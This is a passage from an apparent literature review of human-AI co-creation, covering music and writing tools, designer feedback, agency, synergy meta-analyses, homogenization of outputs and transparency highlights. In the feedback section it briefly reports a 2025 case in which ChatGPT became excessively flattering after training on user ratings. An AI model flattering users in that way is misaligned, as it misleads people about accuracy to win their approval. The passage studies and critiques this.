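The most useful result for designers is that steering helped people express fear and conflict, but did no better than choosing from random pieces for the sadness and curiosity cards. Music Transformer tended to produce coherent, melodic music, so its random pieces often suited simple moods. To convey fear, one composer began with slow, quiet music and steered the last chunk to be faster and much lower, to suggest an attack by killer plants. This result is tentative because the 26 pairs were spread over five cards,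 with only about five pairs per card. But it fits with what is known about mode collapse, in that users need controls most when they want something the model seldom produces by default.

### From a story to a musical instruction

The steering menus assume that a composer knows that fear might call for slow, low notes. Wu and colleagues address the step before that. They help people turn a story into musical instructions using five pairs of opposites, which they call *schemas*: high and low, strong and weak, fast and slow, soft and hard, tense and harmonious. Suppose the idea is a child chasing a butterfly:

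1. The user picks one or two theme words, such as "butterfly" and "joy".
2. They list qualities of each. The butterfly is delicate and agile, and joy is positive and relaxed.
3. They match each quality to a schema with the help of a map. Here the results are weak, fast, high and harmonious.
4. They turn the schemas into instructions, such as music that gets softer, a fast rhythm and a higher range of notes.

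In the first of two experiments, 94 people used this method to write prompts on two themes, while another 94 used a reference sheet of musical terms. On seven-point scales, the schema group rated their method 0.30 points higher for effectiveness and 0.29 points higher for control, both small to moderate effects. They also took longer and found their method slightly harder to use, though the difference in ease of use was not statistically significant.

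Nobody in this experiment heard any music, because Wu and colleagues wanted to separate the method from the quality of a particular model. The schema group's prompts named more specific musical features, such as "high register", while the others often used words close to the theme, such as "warm" and "train". More specific prompts should give users more control, but only if the music model follows them, which the experiment didn't test.

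The second experiment used the chain of ideas in reverse. Sixty people heard eight AI-generated pieces based on prompts from the first experiment, and half of the listeners also saw explanations of how the musical features related to the theme. These listeners said they understood the music better and thought it fitted the theme better. The gain in understanding was larger for pieces with unusual interpretations, such as a plum blossom represented by low, slow music.

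The explanations also changed how people asked for revisions. People who had seen them were more likely to name a musical feature to change and the quality it should express. Wu and colleagues conclude that control over art depends on being able to work out where the result differs from what the user intended. This seems right, because a user who knows only that the music feels wrong can do little but try again.

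### What practising musicians wanted

Novices often need help expressing an idea in musical terms, but musicians who know the terms have other priorities. In *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design*, Krol, Llano Rodriguez and Loor Paredes (2025) designed a tool with 13 practising musicians, including a jazz performer, a horn player, songwriters and producers. The musicians at the first workshop rejected the idea of an AI collaborator but liked that of a tool that would offer variations on their own music. A different group at the second workshop asked for control over both how much the music changed and in what way.

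The resulting tool hides some notes in a piece and has a model predict replacements. Hiding more notes gives more variation. Users can also choose which bars to change, add new notes, and decide which properties of a note the model may alter, such as its pitch, length or loudness.

Six musicians used it in their own studios and homes for two weeks. They usually kept a few good moments and discarded the rest, and several developed those fragments into finished pieces of their own. Their backgrounds affected which controls they liked. A musician who had played the drums had the best results with rhythm, while others mostly changed pitch. The "position" control, which sets when a note starts within a bar, confused a classical pianist because its name is not a musical term. An electronic composer used to digital music files understood it immediately. The time-signature control seemed to have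 no effect.

More control may not always be better. One musician wrote in her journal that she first tried to make the tool fit her usual way of composing, but decided that its main benefit was "forcing me to relinquish some of that control". It gave her chords she would not have chosen. This is one person's experience over two weeks, but some composers who used the radio interface also liked being surprised.

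### Revising part of an output

A user who likes most of an output needs a way to change the rest without losing the good part. Calliope lets composers highlight bars and regenerate only those. Cococo lets users do the same with any passage they select.

Local revision of a piece works best if the model can use what comes both before and after the gap. Many music models generate from start to finish, so they are better at continuing a piece than at repairing the middle. Designers who want to offer local revision therefore have to consider whether a model can use context on both sides when they choose one.

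MusiChat lets users make such changes through conversation. It stores the current state of the piece and separates the musical structure that fits the lyrics from how the music is performed, so a user can ask for another style and keep the same song. Liao and colleagues report that MusiChat supports coherent work over several turns. Conversation is convenient for broad changes such as "make it more like jazz", but the instruction gap returns when a change is small and hard to describe. For example, moving one note by hand is easier than explaining which note to move.

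A label tool could combine these methods. The curator would correct a date by hand, select a dull sentence and ask for a replacement, and lock the sentences that a colleague had already approved. Locking is important because a model asked to shorten one sentence may also rewrite the sentences around it.

### Learning from a designer's corrections

Editing by hand fixes only one output, so a user who makes the same correction every time will want the system to learn it. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *GUIDE* for *generative user interfaces*, which are app screens that software creates while people are using the app. A designer therefore can't check all of these screens in advance.

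GUIDE works inside Figma, a design program. It starts with a few existing screens and a written style guide that a language model derives from them. The designer describes a new screen, receives eight candidates, chooses one and edits it with ordinary design tools. The finished screen becomes a new example for the generator. The system also updates a scoring model, which later picks the best of eight candidates for the app's users.

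An edit can have several meanings. If a designer makes a button green, they may want all buttons green or only that one. GUIDE therefore writes four new versions of the style guide, each based on a different interpretation of the edits. It uses each version to generate two of the next eight candidates, then keeps the version that produced the candidate the designer chooses.

Twelve practitioners with 1.5 to 6 years' experience each designed four screens for each of two apps. They then compared screens from their corrected system with screens from the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the corrected system in 61.5 per cent of the 239 comparisons that had a winner, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Eight of the 12 preferred it overall, three were evenly split and one preferred the original.

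This gain is real but modest, and it took considerable work. Participants made an average of 28 edits per screen, in a little over three minutes. One participant repeatedly made edits that had no effect on later screens. Several wanted to explain an edit in words or set a lasting rule at the start, which would be a more direct way to make all buttons green, for example. The study didn't compare GUIDE with this simpler method, so it can't show that learning from edits is better than letting designers write the rules themselves.

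### User feedback as a slower control

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also let users influence what a system produces, but much more slowly. A rating goes to the company, which may later use it to change the system for everyone, but it does not fix the output the user rated.

For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. In a heuristic evaluation, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each judged three of 12 products against 11 criteria, such as whether feedback buttons were easy to find and clearly worded. The team then designed a new feedback tool and tested it with 13 eBay users.

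The research found that designers often leave users unsure what they are rating. When a response contained both text and recommended products, people disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below it referred to the text, the products or the whole feature. Some thought the buttons were just for voting and looked elsewhere to report serious harm. Users noticed the buttons more easily below an output than on top of an image. Most liked having a short list of common problems and a box for details, partly because it made them think the company would act on their feedback.

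The feedback forms often mentioned benefits to the company, such as improving the model, but not to the user. This is a serious weakness because people have little reason to fill in a form that won't help them. A product could offer an immediate benefit by using feedback to revise the output. For example, a curator who marks a label as "too formal" could get a less formal draft, while the company receives the rating.

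More feedback doesn't always improve a model. Frik and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. One cause was a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rating shows whether someone liked an answer, but not whether it was accurate or useful. Feedback could also make outputs more alike if users share the preference for typical text that Zhang and colleagues found in raters.

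The findings are useful for designing feedback forms, but all the evaluators worked for eBay and all the users were its customers. The users also acted out problems the researchers gave them. We therefore can't tell from the study how many people would give feedback in everyday use, or whether their feedback would improve the outputs.

### When more control is worth the effort

Most of these studies support giving people more control than a prompt and a "regenerate" button. The evidence that such controls improve how people feel is stronger than the evidence that they improve what people make. Cococo's users felt much more capable, but nobody else judged their music. In *Expressive Communication*, listeners noticed an improvement, but it was much smaller than composers' sense of control would suggest. That feeling may be reason enough to provide the controls for someone composing for pleasure,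 but a curator with 200 labels to finish will care more about whether they save time.

Extra controls take time to learn and use, and they aren't always worth the time. Steering made little difference when random pieces already suited the mood. Even among the 12 practitioners who used GUIDE, one averaged seven edits per screen and another 51, so a fixed sequence of steps would have frustrated some of them. A sensible default is to produce a first draft from very little input and let users open the controls when the draft isn't good enough.

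Novices and experts also need different controls. In the song contest, teams with professional musicians often had AI write only the lyrics and melodies, so that the musicians could arrange the song themselves. Teams with less musical expertise often used models that generated melody, harmony, bass and drums together. Experts may therefore want to choose which parts of the work to hand over more than they want extra sliders. Novices may need larger units to work with, and labels that describe an effect they can hear.

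These differences come from studies of different tools, and none of the experiments gave novices and experts the same controls. Experience with a subject is also different from experience with AI. A curator may know what a good label needs but not what "temperature" means, while a new assistant who uses chatbots every day may understand the setting but not what the label needs. The label tool could offer both a menu for choosing the audience and a button for a shorter version, let the curator edit and lock individual sentences, and keep the model's technical settings on a separate screen.

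## Dividing creative work between a person and a model

Menus and locks let a user change what a model makes, but they don't determine who chooses the idea, writes the draft or decides when it is finished. Researchers who study co-creation ask how to divide this work, whether people feel the result is theirs, and whether it is better than what the person or the model would have made alone.

### Agency and control

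Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, distinguish agency from control, which people often confuse. *Agency* is starting an action on purpose and directing it towards a goal. *Control* is the means of carrying it out, such as a button, a command or an edit. A curator exercises agency by deciding that a label should mention the looting of the jug, then uses a control, such as a prompt or keyboard, to get it into the text.

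A user can have control without much agency, or agency without much control. A tool with twenty sliders for tone and length offers plenty of control, but the user has little agency if the software has already chosen the story. A film director has agency with less direct control, deciding what a scene should show while someone else operates the camera. Zhang and colleagues also describe AI systems as having "apparent agency", meaning that they seem to users to act on their own. They treat whether software can really intend anything as a question for philosophers.

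### The choices in a co-creative system

Rezwana and Maher (2022), in *Designing Creative AI Partners with COFI*, list the choices a designer makes when a person and an AI system work on the same artifact. COFI stands for Co-Creative Framework for Interaction Design. It draws mostly on research into how people collaborate, and it covers both how the two sides deal with each other and what each does to the artifact:

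| Choice | Options | Example from a museum-label tool |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Take turns, or work at the same time | The tool waits until the curator has finished typing |
| Tasks | Share one task, or divide the work | The curator picks the angle and the tool writes the draft |
| Timing | Planned, or spontaneous | The tool makes suggestions only when the curator asks |
| Mimicry | Copy the person, or not | The tool imitates the curator's last sentence |
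| Messages from the person | Deliberate, or unintended | The curator marks a draft "too formal" |
| Messages from the AI | Text, speech, images, touch or movement | The tool explains why it left out a date |
| Creative process | Generate, evaluate, or define the concept | The tool assesses a draft the curator wrote |
| Type of contribution | Create, extend, transform or refine | The tool adds a sentence to the curator's opening |
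| Similarity | Close to the person's ideas, or far from them | The tool proposes an angle the curator hadn't considered |

Unintended messages are signals people give off without meaning to, such as a bored expression. Rezwana and Maher use the example of a shared drawing to explain the types of contribution. Drawing a tree creates something new, adding a branch extends the tree, turning the branch into a flower transforms it, and adding detail to the branch refines it.

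The best choice depends on the work. Taking turns gives a writer time to think, but people who danced with a virtual partner called LuminAI had a worse experience when it took turns with them, because they disliked letting it lead. Software that stays close to the user's ideas, which Rezwana and Maher call a "pleasing" agent, suits someone with a definite style. They recommend a "provoking" agent, which offers something different, to people who want variety. In the IBM framework's terms, a pleasing agent suits optimization and a provoking one suits exploration.

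### Three models of interaction in 92 systems

Rezwana and Maher used COFI to classify 92 co-creative systems from 1996 to 2021. Software then grouped the systems by their choices, and three models emerged:

- *Generative pleasing* systems (67 of the 92) take turns with the user, do a separate part of the work and produce something close to what the user asked for. In one of them, the user picks an emotion and the system generates music to match.
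- *Improvisational* systems (9) work on the same task as the user at the same time, without a plan. LuminAI is an example.
- *Advisory* systems (16) evaluate the user's work as well as generating their own. A game designer can give Sentient World a rough map, for example, and it assesses the map and suggests several refined versions.

Very few systems helped to define the concept, such as a character's traits before the writer begins a story. In 82.6 per cent of systems, the AI could communicate with the user only through the artifact, and 21.7 per cent gave users no deliberate way to communicate with the AI. In one drawing program, users could only signal to the AI that their turn was over.

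These figures describe research prototypes from before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to current products. A chatbot can explain a draft, ask about the audience or point out a doubtful date. But a product built on the same model may still return a finished label without comment, so designers still have to decide what the software should tell the user.

Rezwana and Maher think more communication would improve both the collaboration and its results. The evidence they cite is mostly about coordination and satisfaction. For example, visual cues from Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba, helped it and a human musician stay in time. They also recommend collecting unintended signals, such as gaze and facial expression, to find out what users like. This is harder to justify for everyday work, because it means pointing a camera at users to learn preferences they could state themselves.

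*AI Drawing Partner* (Davis and Rafner, 2025) describes a program that fills some of these gaps. The user and the software draw on one canvas, in turns or at the same time. The user can vote contributions up or down and request a sketch, and an on-screen character comments in speech bubbles. Davis and Rafner tested the program in ten sessions with one expert artist and found that the pattern of interaction differed between abstract and representational drawings. These sessions are useful for studying how co-creation unfolds, but they can't show whether the extra communication leads to better drawings.

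### From passive tool to cooperative partner

Zhang and colleagues classified co-creation systems by how much initiative the AI takes. They searched leading HCI conferences for papers on co-creation that mention agency, and found 106 that describe a system in enough detail to classify. Eighteen systems were passive, acting only when the user called on them. Another 34 reacted to what the user did, 12 started actions under certain conditions, 9 took the initiative themselves, and 33 were "co-operative", working alongside the user.

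The counts are rough because the review's definitions shift. It first defines "semi-active" systems as those that start actions under certain conditions, but later as those that give support on request. "Passive" likewise changes from acting only on request to having a subtle influence on a group. A label tool that interrupts when it finds a wrong date and one that waits for the curator to press "check" could therefore both count as "semi-active".

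The review's account of who makes decisions is more useful to designers. It covers whether authority lies with the person, the AI or both, whether this can change during the work, and how large the decisions are. Size matters because a tool that suggests whole paragraphs makes more decisions than one that suggests sentences. Dhillon and colleagues found in a 2024 study that paragraph suggestions may improve the writing but make writers feel less ownership of it.

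Zhang and colleagues also list twelve kinds of control, three for each stage of an interaction:

| Stage | Kinds of control |
|---|---|
| Input | Help with making a request; memory of earlier work and its context; information about what the system is doing |
| Action | Several ways to interact, such as text, sketches and gestures; an agreed division of roles; ways to focus processing on the important parts |
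| Output | Editing, accepting or rejecting the result; help that adapts to the user; a display of the reasoning steps |
| Feedback | Displays of the system's confidence; explanations and highlighting; repeated rounds of feedback |

Several of these, such as a display of confidence, inform the user but don't carry out the user's intentions, so they don't fit the review's definition of control. The list also doesn't rank the twelve or show which improve the work. It works best as a reminder of what a design may have left out. A label tool, for instance, might have good editing functions but no memory of the angles the curator has already rejected.

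### What gives writers agency and ownership

Many designers assume that writers will feel in charge as long as they approve the final text. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, found that this covers only part of what writers want. They built three writing programs that did the same thing, which was to add about 100 words from GPT-3.5 to the end of a story. Only the presentation differed:

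- *Wordsworth* looked like a conversation with an assistant.
- *Autowrite* looked like a tool, with menus for tone and style and sliders for "creativity" and "verbosity".
- *Magic Quill* had a single button surrounded by sparkles.

Nine professional creative writers and nine other people each used one program for 15 minutes and then gave an interview. They described three sources of control. *Explicit control* came from buttons, menus and requests. *Implicit control* came from the text they had already written, which influenced what the model wrote next. *Writing-process control* came from being able to work in their usual way.

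Having the final say over edits gave enough control over the writing process to people who normally edit as they write, since they could delete the sentences they disliked and carry on. For a novelist who described writing as an "invitation to my subconscious to surprise me", though, large blocks of text from the model spoiled the surprise, and deleting them afterwards couldn't restore it. Another writer liked to improvise and didn't want to state any intention in advance, which a prompt requires.

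Ownership also had several sources: the words and voice (*stylistic ownership*), the ideas (*conceptual ownership*) and the work put in (*effort-based ownership*). One writer needed to have "sweated it out" before claiming a text. The novelist compared the problem to a story about pancake mix in the 1950s. Buyers supposedly felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the maker told them to add an egg too, although the mix didn't need one.

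Autowrite's menus and sliders weren't connected to the model. Some people still felt more confident because of them, while another noticed that they "didn't really seem to make much difference". Controls that do nothing can therefore give users a sense of agency, which is a good reason not to judge a control only by asking users how much in charge they feel, as many of the music studies did. Carrera and colleagues used the deception to keep the three programs equivalent, but in a product it would mislead users about what they had decided.

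The distinctions between kinds of control and ownership are more convincing than the claims about what causes them. Carrera and colleagues suggest that the chat version made people care more about ideas, but only six people used each version, and one of the people quoted as evidence had used Autowrite. They also report that professionals tended to care about style and the other writers about ideas, then conclude that ownership depends more on the interface than on the type of writer. The study is too small to separate these two explanations.

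The safest course for the label tool is to let people contribute in different ways. One curator may be happy to supply the angle and correct the model's draft, while another may want to write every sentence and have the model check the facts.

### Whether the combination does better than either alone

A person with AI help can do better than the same person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it *augmentation* when the combination beats the person alone, and *synergy* when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

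Their meta-analysis pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result is expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. For example, if labels score 6 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a *g* of 0.5 corresponds to an average of 7.

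On average the combinations showed augmentation but not synergy. Later meta-analyses give a similar picture. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, look only at creative tasks:

| Meta-analysis | Combination compared with people alone | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
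|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 (mostly older AI) | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 (generative AI) | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| Holzner and colleagues, 2025 (creative tasks) | 0.27 | Not calculated |

The results for creative work in the 2024 analysis were somewhat promising. Tasks in which people created something had a synergy score of 0.19, compared with −0.27 for tasks in which they chose between fixed options, and the difference was statistically significant. But the creation score was based on only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero, so it doesn't establish that a person and a model creating together outperform the better of the two working alone.

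When people outperformed the AI, adding it also produced synergy (0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

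If the same holds for creative work, synergy will become harder to achieve as models improve, unless people do the parts they are still better at. The 2026 analysis offers some support for dividing the work this way, since combinations did better by both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and studies that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

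AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. A model from another company checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no errors. A bigger limitation is that the synergy figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measure the AI alone. The peer-reviewed studies in the analysis also tend to test older models than the ones people now use.

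Holzner and colleagues found a small gain of 0.27 on creative tasks, but it loses statistical significance when any one of certain studies is removed. The gain was larger for laypeople (0.65) and for thinking up products (0.74), but close to zero for academics and business professionals, and for creative writing. A new museum assistant may therefore gain more from the label tool than an experienced curator would.

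Whether synergy is the right test depends on whether the AI could be used alone. A museum that requires a curator to approve every label doesn't have that option, so it needs to know only whether the tool helps the curator. A business that is free to automate also needs to know whether a person working with the AI does better than the AI alone, because showing that people do better with AI than without it isn't enough to justify keeping them involved.

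### Better stories that resemble one another

Each of these scores applies to a single piece of work. Doshi and Hauser (2024) also compared the pieces with one another in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*. Their 293 participants wrote short stories with no AI help, one plot idea from GPT-4 or up to five. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative and enjoyable, but the average similarity between stories rose by 10.7 per cent with one idea and by 8.9 per cent with up to five.

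Each writer is better off accepting a good idea from a model, but if all of them accept much the same one, readers get less variety. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this a social dilemma. No writer notices the loss, because it shows only when someone compares the stories.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski also found that ideas people produced with ChatGPT were more alike than those from unaided brainstorming, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026). The same paper cites Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. That result is weaker evidence about co-creation, because GPT-4 wrote its essays alone.

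The size of the loss is uncertain. Holzner and colleagues put it at 0.86 standard deviations, which is large, but they had only six comparisons from four studies. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of 61 results from 19 studies, found a small effect. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports it as 0.33. The smaller figure is more credible because it is based on far more evidence. Even a small effect could matter if millions of people use the same few models.

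In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) argue that the loss of diversity comes from how designers set up the AI. Doshi and Hauser used one prompt to generate plot ideas for everyone writing on the same topic. When Wan and Kalman ran such a prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had a model write 30 plots in the style of each of ten invented people, who differed in culture, interests and ways of thinking. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83.

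People who received these plots wrote stories that were as varied as those written without AI, and possibly more varied when they received a single plot. This is good evidence that the loss of variety isn't inevitable, but the problem remains in practice because an ordinary chatbot doesn't give each user a different persona, and mode collapse leads it to repeat the same ideas. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that variety falls as more people adopt the same AI agent, even as the quality of each piece rises. More varied agents and finer-grained interaction helped preserve variety.

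A museum visitor may read 50 labels in an afternoon. If an AI tool drafts the labels and opens every one with a question, the visitor will notice repetition that curators missed when they approved the labels one at a time. The tool could catch this by comparing each new draft with the labels already in the room.

### Where in the process a person adds most

If a person does only one part of the work, it matters which part. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with stories that passed through six stages. One contributor wrote a plan, the next wrote a draft, and two rounds of review and revision followed. Some stories were written only by people and some only by AI agents. For the rest, people took one role and AI did the others. The study had 333 participants and produced 427 stories, which independent readers rated for creativity.

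All-AI chains produced more creative but less varied stories than all-human chains. Stories were more varied when people wrote the plan, and the later AI stages neither undid this nor made the stories less creative. Having people revise the stories also added variety, but lowered creativity ratings. Having them write or review the draft added much less variety.

Differences in how people and AI agents edited may help explain this. People more often removed or transformed parts of a story, while AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on what was there, so an unusual plan had a good chance of surviving to the end.

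This finding counts against the common arrangement in which AI writes and a person corrects. But each participant worked on strangers' material and saw only what the previous stage had passed on. Someone revising a story they planned knows what it is meant to achieve and may well improve it. The raters also weren't experts. The study supports asking people for their idea before showing them a draft, but gives little reason to take away their final say. Final revision of a museum label also catches wrong dates, and creativity ratings don't measure accuracy.

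A study of advertisements by Chen and Chan (2024), which Wan and Kalman describe, also suggests that the AI's role matters. Advertisements became 60 per cent more similar when AI wrote them for people, compared with 32 per cent when it reviewed what people had written.

### Fixation on examples from the AI

Asking for the person's idea first may also help prevent *design fixation*, which means getting stuck on an early idea. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes three mental habits behind it: people find it hard to see any use for an object but its usual one, are reluctant to leave a strategy they know, and tend to take the easiest path. A finished example encourages all three, and the paper cites evidence that people who rely too much on AI fixate on its solutions.

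An AI example may be especially hard to resist because it looks complete. A polished picture of a chair seems to need only small changes, unlike a colleague's rough sketch. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article in which researchers discuss four of their own studies, warns that people may anchor on AI suggestions that seem "good enough" and narrow their search too early.

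Chen and colleagues asked ten novice designers to create office chairs with ChatGPT and Midjourney, and collected 96 designs to examine alongside entries from a design competition. They conclude that models, as well as people, show "fixation". Their definition attributes this to "unconscious bias", which is a confusing way to describe software. "Mode collapse" is a clearer name for a model's narrow output, and using separate terms helps because the remedies differ. Varied prompts can widen what the model offers, but a user who has already settled on the first chair may ignore the alternatives. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't measure how much the tools affected the designers' own fixation.

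Designers can delay the AI's examples until users have written down an idea or two. Wan and Kalman cite a 2025 study in which Bordas and colleagues tried several methods from design research for breaking fixation. Introducing new, unrelated knowledge worked best. A label tool could, for instance, offer the curator a fact about medieval metal prices instead of another opening sentence.

### Partner or tool

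Researchers disagree about whether to call such a system a partner. Rezwana and Maher want AI that can offer opinions and criticism, so that users see it as "a co-equal creative partner rather than a mere tool". The word is useful to designers because those who think only of tools, which normally wait for instructions, may never consider a system that questions the plan or suggests a different one. COFI's models of interaction came from using human collaboration as a source of ideas. "Partner" also reflects how creative work can develop, since the model's suggestion may lead somewhere the user had not intended.

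The case against calling AI a partner is that a partner shares a goal and is accountable for its part of the work. A comedy writer in Carrera and colleagues' study said a human colleague can explain why a line works, while an AI "can't defend those choices". Unlike Wordsworth, a current chatbot could produce a defence on request, but it still wouldn't have to apologise to the community whose history a label had misrepresented. Holzner and colleagues prefer to call generative AI an "augmentative tool", and the musicians at Krol and colleagues' first workshop also wanted a tool, not a collaborator. Microsoft's preferred button label, "Summarize with copilot", also treats the AI as a tool.

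People may also describe the relationship in whichever way suits them. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Draxler and colleagues, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, which found that people often didn't feel they owned AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. Someone who takes credit this way could also blame the "partner" for a mistake.

Calling a model a "tool" can mislead too. Unlike a hammer, a model may suggest what to make and supply the plot, the angle and most of the words. The label makes it easy to overlook that influence, including the model's tendency to make different people's work more alike. It can also lead people to blame only the user for faults that the developer should have prevented.

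It is therefore reasonable to call the model a "partner" when describing how the interaction works, but that label shouldn't determine who is responsible. Designers can make responsibility clear by recording what each side contributed and naming the person who approved the result. Hoque and colleagues built a writing tool that tracks which text came from the AI, and writers who used it felt more agency and ownership. A museum could keep a similar record, showing that a curator chose the angle, the model wrote the draft and the curator checked the date.

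## Helping users understand outputs and judge when to trust them

A curator who signs off a label is responsible for it, so they need to know whether the draft is right. Companies often promise "transparency" to help with this, but the word covers several kinds of information, some of which make people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

### Four things called transparency

People who want a transparent system may be asking for any of four things:

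| What the user wants to know | What the label tool might show |
|---|---|
| What can the system do? | It condenses catalogue records well but often gets attributions wrong |
| How likely is this output to be right? | The date in the second sentence is doubtful |
| Where did the output come from? | The owner's name comes from the catalogue, and the model added the rest |
| Why did the output take this form? | The draft leaves out the excavation because the curator asked for a label for young children |

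A system can provide one of these without the others. A company may publish excellent test results and still not warn users that a particular date could be wrong. A draft may link every claim to the catalogue without showing why it opens with the smith. Software that acts as well as writes should also show what it plans to do.

Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, judge transparency by whether it helps people achieve their goals. Someone generating a poem for fun may need very little. Liao and Vaughan also distinguish a *functional* understanding, knowing what a system can do and how to use it, from a *mechanistic* one, knowing how it works inside. A curator mostly needs the functional kind, while a developer diagnosing a fault may need both.

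Even the functional kind is hard to provide for language models, because their abilities are open-ended and companies keep many details secret. Sample prompts and answers can mislead because the company chooses which ones to show. A finished product may also combine a model with a search engine, filters and extra instructions, so a test score for the model alone may be a poor guide to the label tool built on it. Liao and Vaughan add that information is frustrating if people can't act on it. A warning about a doubtful date is more useful next to a button that opens the catalogue record.

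### What programmers ask about generative tools

Designers can ask users which information matters to them. For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) held nine workshops with 43 software engineers, data scientists and researchers at a large technology company. Participants saw real output from a code generator and imagined being Alex, a programmer whose team was about to start using the tool. They then listed everything Alex would want to know.

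The team sorted the questions into 11 categories. Questions about input were the most common, at about 16 per cent. People asked what the system could work from and how specific a request had to be. After that, they most often asked what the system could produce, how it worked in general, how well it performed, and how to change a request to get a better result. Questions about why the system had produced a particular output ranked only seventh, and most of them followed a surprising or suspicious result.

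This partly supports Weisz and colleagues' suggestion that reasons matter less when the user just wants a good artifact. Programmers mostly wanted to know how to use the tool well, and Liao and Vaughan summarise the same study as showing that people wanted explanations mainly to improve their prompts. But the programmers did want reasons when something looked wrong.

The ranking shows how often people asked each type of question, not how much the answer would have helped them. Most participants had worked with AI before, but they were reacting to a scenario rather than using the tool for a real task. People who have used a code generator for a year probably ask less about input and more about particular failures.

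Sun and colleagues also showed participants four possible features. One was a wavy underline on code that the model had generated with low confidence. Participants thought it would direct their attention to weak code but wouldn't be enough by itself. They wanted to know why the code was doubtful, see what else the model could have written, and test it on the spot. For the system's documentation, they most often asked for examples and tutorials. They also wanted to know whether the AI, a colleague or someone else had written a piece of code, so they would know who was accountable for it.

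### Highlighting improbable words

The easiest way to build a wavy underline is to mark every token that the model gave a low probability, but this *generation probability* measures how predictable a word was, not whether it is true.

Suppose the model is writing that a smith made the jug, and gives "made" a probability of 45 per cent, "crafted" 30 per cent and "produced" 25 per cent. If the software highlights everything below 70 per cent, it will highlight the verb whichever one the model picks, though all three are correct. The same model might give the date "1450" a probability of 95 per cent because many similar jugs are from that year. If this jug is from 1380, the software will highlight the correct verb but not the wrong date.

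Agarwal, Talamadupula and colleagues (2020) report in *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation* that the IBM engineers who tried the code translator with pop-up menus couldn't see why the tool had marked brackets, quotation marks and comments as doubtful. One said of a highlighted line, "I would write that line of code with 100% confidence."

The researchers then translated 400 programs and ran the results through a linter, a program that flags likely mistakes and poor style. They calculated the correlation between the model's uncertainty about each line and each of the 20 most common warnings. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, the highest correlation was 0.11 and most were below 0.1. Highlights based on the model's probabilities would therefore have been a poor guide to the faults the linter found. Linters miss many errors of logic, though,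 so the test doesn't rule out a link between low confidence and more serious bugs.

### Highlighting what people are likely to edit

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared highlights based on generation probability with highlights based on programmers' edits. For the edit-based highlights, they had programmers correct three flawed pieces of code from OpenAI's Codex model, with six people working on each piece, and marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. For the probability-based highlights, they marked tokens with a generation probability below 69.4 per cent, a threshold that highlighted almost the same amount of text.

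Thirty other programmers each worked on all three pieces, one with no highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one with likely edits highlighted. They had up to ten minutes for each:

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests that the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
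| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted, and they typed less than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, though they look large. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, because 44 per cent of people ran out of time when they saw likely edits, compared with 70 per cent in each of the other two conditions.

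Improbable tokens were a poor guide because the highlights often fell where the model had many acceptable ways to continue, such as the start of a function or the name of a new variable. In one task, the highlights also missed obvious errors, including a keyword that doesn't exist in Python. One programmer said there were so many highlights that they became "noise".

Highlighting the tokens people were likely to edit also led them to change more of those tokens. They left 35 per cent unchanged with highlights, compared with 54 per cent without. Highlighting improbable tokens had little effect, with people leaving 74 per cent unchanged with highlights and 77 per cent without.

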